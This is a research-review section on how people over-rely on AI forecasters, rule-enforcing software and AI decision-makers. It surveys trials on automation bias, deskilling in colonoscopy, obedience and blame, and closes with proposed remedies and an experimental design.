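An easily checked verdict makes people safer only if somebody checks it. Overreliance can take four forms, and the trader could fall into any of them with all three kinds of software:

| Effect | Forecaster | Rule enforcer | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | She buys because of a bad forecast | She drops a sound trade after a mistaken block | She lets a bad trade stand |
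| Missing what the system didn't flag | She ignores a risk that the forecast left out | She reads "passed" as "approved" | She stops looking at the account |
| Losing skill | She can no longer assess a company | She stops keeping track of her losses | She forgets how to trade |
| Shifting blame | "The forecast was wrong" | "It went through, so I assumed it was fine" | "I didn't make that trade" |

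Most experiments have studied people who receive forecasts or advice, especially doctors. The evidence on rule enforcers is thinner and less direct.

### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which covered how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

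The doctors given faulty advice scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. The advice was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

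Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had received it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so we can't tell whether the doctors given faulty advice did worse than they would have alone.

Experience protects somewhat against relying too much on AI. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The effect could be different in a clinic, because a real system would make far fewer errors and these ratings had no consequences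 for patients.

People don't seem to trust a wrong answer just because a machine produced it. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same bad advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. The difficulty of checking the advice may matter more, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

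This should favour enforcers with simple numerical rules, because the trader can easily spot a wrong block and report it. It wouldn't favour a language model that blocks orders for being "reckless".

### Giving up money because of a prediction

A forecast can affect people even when they never see it. *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from philosophy. A participant can take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI predicted she would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted she would take both. She doesn't know the prediction, but she knows the contents can no longer change. Whatever Box B contains, taking both boxes pays $1 more.

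The researchers ran four studies with 1,305 people in total. In the first two, 41% to 45% of those who heard about an AI prediction took only Box B, giving up the sure dollar, compared with 15% to 26% when a random device filled the box. Overall, hearing about an AI prediction made the odds of giving up the dollar 3.39 times as high. Yet no AI had predicted anything, and the researchers had told participants nothing about the AI's accuracy.

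About 43% of the AI group gave up the dollar, so the average loss was 43 cents. That is 43% of what a person gets by taking both boxes if Box B is empty ($1), and 11% if it is full ($4).

Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational, and Naito and Shirado don't call these participants irrational. Someone might treat her own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If she thinks that the AI is right with probability p, then

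value of Box B alone = 3p

value of both boxes = 1 × p + 4 × (1 − p) = 4 − 3p

so she should take only Box B if p is above two-thirds. But the AI groups in the second study put its accuracy at only 62% to 63% on average, and those who took one box didn't give significantly different estimates from those who took two. Even by this reasoning, then, many of them probably had too little faith in the AI to justify giving up the dollar.

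In the fourth study, people played five rounds and learned the result after each one. For about half of them, the AI always predicted they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. In the last round, 31% of this group still took only Box B. Others had switched to taking both, which raised the AI's apparent accuracy from 48.5% to 69.3% even though its prediction never changed.

Human experts' predictions have this effect too. In imagined everyday situations, such as a job interview, people made the equivalent of the one-box choice 11% of the time with no prediction, 27% with an AI's prediction and 37% with a human expert's. A rule enforcer doesn't predict what someone will do, so it shouldn't have this effect, but people may still obey a rule that has no purpose.

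### Obeying a pointless rule

In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested the obedience of 977 Americans. Each participant saw 20 coins worth 10 cents each on a screen, and one coin disappeared every second. They could press a button at any time to keep the remaining coins. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus, which happened after 12 seconds, so obeying cost them $1.20. Breaking the rule harmed nobody and carried no penalty.

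About 64% waited, whether they had learned that ChatGPT or another participant chose the rule. The two groups were also about equally likely to think that others would follow the rule, and that others would disapprove of breaking it. People who felt closer to whoever chose the rule, human or AI, expected more obedience from others, and their own choices depended more on those expectations.

This suggests that an AI label doesn't change a rule's authority. However, the AI in the study wrote a rule, whereas an enforcer applies rules that humans wrote. The study also had no group that received a forecast. We can't conclude from 64% here and 43% in the Newcomb experiment that rules influence people more than predictions do, because the tasks and costs were different.

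If people obey pointless rules this readily, they may not complain when a useful rule goes out of date. They can also follow a rule literally and forget its purpose, like the doctors who filled in the compulsory pain assessment as fast as they could. People may even start to treat a limit as a target. A trader who would once have bought $100,000 of a share might come to see anything up to $250,000 as reasonable. That would be a serious drawback of numerical limits, but there seems to be no good experiment testing for it with an AI enforcer.

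### Dismissing sound warnings

People often rely too little on soft blocks. Many doctors close prescribing alerts because most are false, and the Citigroup trader overrode warnings without reading the whole list. A newer trial shows that this can happen even when the warnings are good.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics in Kenya to work with or without AI Consult, the record-checking tool discussed earlier. An expert panel examined 1,000 of its most serious (red) alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

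Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The difference was not significant, and after adjustment the estimate slightly favoured the AI. Results might have been better if clinicians had followed more of the alerts, but the trial didn't test this.

Doctors can also fail to use good advice that comes without an alert. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, doctors scored 76% on difficult written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious could therefore do harm, because they would reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice.

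### Treating silence as clearance

A person who gets used to warnings may stop looking where there are none. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

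The readers could still do better overall with the AI if it found enough cancers itself. Suppose that they would find 71% of all cancers alone, that they act on every correct prompt, and that the AI flags a share s. Together they find more than the readers alone if

s + 0.39 × (1 − s) > 0.71

which is true when s is above about 52%. A large Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews is consistent with this. Among 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group.

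By the same calculation, a perfectly accurate rule enforcer can make its user less safe when the danger lies outside its rules. The trader's software has no rule about bankruptcy, so s is zero for that danger. If the trader would spot 71 of 100 failing companies without the software but only 39 after learning to rely on it, she misses 32 more, and the software catches none of them.

These figures come from prompts based on predictions, so they may not hold for rule enforcers. A pass could mislead people more than a low risk score does, because it sounds final. But if a pass lists the rules it covers, people can more easily see what nobody has checked.

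### Losing skill

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Sánchez reports that in one trial of 685 patients, AI raised the share with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

A Polish study published in 2025 examined how doctors performed without AI after they had become used to its help. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, it covered 19 doctors at four centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

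The doctors could have become less attentive without forgetting how to find adenomas. The study also compared two periods in one country, so differences in patients or season might explain part of the decline.

A later Norwegian study did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. These are the shares of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

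| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly from before to after. For the experienced doctors, the data are hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the Polish one. However, the Norwegian measure excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, and in the trial of 685 patients AI mostly helped with small adenomas. It could therefore miss a loss of skill where AI makes the most difference.

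AI might even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

No study of this kind seems to exist for rule enforcers. By relying on one, the trader would probably lose a narrower skill, such as adding up her losses, than if she let software choose her shares. She would need that skill mainly when the software failed, but lacking it then could be expensive. The Citigroup trader, for example, had to check an order by eye on a day when the price feed was down.

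### Passing on the blame

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether people can escape blame by delegating to a machine. In their laboratory experiment, 149 participants solved visual puzzles. Each then chose whether a third person's payment would depend on their own answers or a delegate's. In one group the delegate was another participant, and in the other it was an algorithm that performed equally well. The third person could raise or lower the decider's pay by up to 40 units (€4) for each possible outcome.

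After a failure, people gave an average of 8.5 units to someone who had used their own answers and 13.0 to someone who had delegated to the machine. With a human delegate, the figures were 7.3 and 8.3, which was not a significant difference. The machine difference was only just significant (p = 0.041), and the researchers tested each group separately instead of testing whether the two gaps differed. Participants didn't delegate significantly more often to the machine than to a human, so they don't seem to have been trying to avoid blame.

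The machine did the whole task in this experiment, so the result applies most directly to AI that decides. Someone who follows a forecast still chooses the action, and someone whose order passes a rule check proposed the order herself, so both should find it harder to deny responsibility for what happens. A rule enforcer's log, if it is well kept, also shows who wrote the rule and who approved each override. But a clerk who sends out a wrongful debt notice may still feel that the system was responsible, and nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

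Blame can also fall on a person who had little control. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which killed ten sailors. The captain had put an unreliable navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed several safeguards. The US Navy charged him with homicide, while those who developed and installed the system faced no known consequences.

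### Remedies and what they cost

The usual remedy is to have a person approve what the system does. Crootof and colleagues object that lawmakers often require this without deciding what the person is for. They list nine possible tasks:

1. Correcting errors
2. Taking over or stopping the system in an emergency
3. Giving reasons for decisions
4. Protecting the dignity of the people affected
5. Taking responsibility
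6. Showing that a human was involved
7. Slowing the process down
8. Keeping a human job
9. Helping users deal with the system

These tasks need different arrangements. If the trader's colleague is there to correct errors, she needs the full file, enough time and the power to say no. If she is only there to slow the trader down, a ten-minute delay might work as well and cost less. If she is there to take responsibility but can't change the outcome, she is in much the same position as the captain.

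People do want to approve some actions. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 students used an AI agent for five everyday tasks. They most wanted the agent to ask first when it was e-mailing a professor (4.65 out of 5). They also regretted letting it act without a preview, even when they considered the result a success. But people who want to approve an action may still not check it carefully after approving it many times.

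General warnings seem to do little. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* cites a randomised trial in which telling medical students that AI can be wrong didn't meaningfully change their diagnoses. (They already gave ChatGPT's feedback little weight, so there may have been little left to change.)

A doctor who writes down her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's has something to compare it with. Sánchez describes forming a view before consulting the system as part of well-calibrated reliance, but doesn't report a trial of requiring it. Forming a view first also takes time. In the Swedish screening trial, AI reduced the reading workload by 44%, and a hospital would lose much of that saving if readers had to examine every image alone first.

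Rule enforcers have an advantage here because the user normally has to propose an action before the software checks it. The trader enters her order with no number on the screen to influence her. But she might take less care if she expects the software to catch her mistakes.

Software often asks for a reason only when someone overrides it. This makes sense for a hard rule, because overrides should be difficult. With a forecaster, it can make overreliance worse, because accepting the forecast takes less work than explaining a disagreement. Sánchez supports a proposal for doctors to record their reasons whether they accept or reject AI advice. This would add paperwork, and people under pressure may paste the same sentence every time.

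A firm could test its reviewers by mixing 20 fake orders into a month's work, all of them obviously bad ideas that break no rule. A reviewer who catches 71% of such orders would find about 14, and one who catches 39% would find about 8. A test of this size can reveal a serious problem, but not a small one. At five minutes per order, it takes 100 minutes of the reviewer's time. The firm also has to make sure that no fake order can reach the market, and that the fakes look real enough that reviewers don't learn to recognise them.

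Doing some colonoscopies without AI may not be enough to keep doctors in practice. The Polish centres already assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI according to the date (summary by the American College of Gastroenterology, 2025), but detection without AI still fell. Also, if AI raises detection by 14.4 percentage points, about 14 fewer patients have an adenoma found for every 100 colonoscopies done without it.

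The trader should keep her limits switched on while she practises. She could predict whether the software will block an order before she sees the result, or check a sample of old orders by hand.

An easier remedy for rule enforcers would be to change the pass message from "approved" to "within your size and loss limits; nobody has checked the company's finances". However, people may start to skip long messages.

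### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to compare reliance on a rule enforcer with reliance on a forecaster in the same task. The Newcomb experiment has no rule, the Bonn study has no forecast, and the medical trials mostly test advice. We therefore don't know which role causes more overreliance.

An experiment could settle much of this by giving participants a set of orders to review and paying them for correct decisions. One program would assess every order, so that the accuracy was the same for everyone. The participants would see its verdicts in one of four versions:

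| | The system only warns | The system can stop the order |
|---|---|---|
| Rule wording | "Breaks the size limit" | The same message, and the order stops |
| Forecast wording | "92% likely to be a mistake" | The same message, and the order stops |

Orders the program didn't flag would show either "within all limits" or a low risk. A fifth group would work without AI. Comparing the rows would show the effect of the wording, and comparing the columns would show the effect of the power to block.

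The orders should include three kinds of error: sound orders that the program flags, bad ones that it should have flagged, and bad ones that no rule covers. Researchers could record how often people accept each kind of error and whether they open the full file. They could measure lost skill by testing everyone without AI before the experiment and again after several weeks of use. To measure blame, they could let a third person who lost money adjust the reviewer's pay, as Feier and colleagues did.

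The most important result would be how often people notice a bad order that the program passed. If each person saw one such order, and the true rates were 39% with one wording and 50% with the other, researchers would need about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five groups would require about 1,600 people, not many more than took part in the Newcomb experiment.
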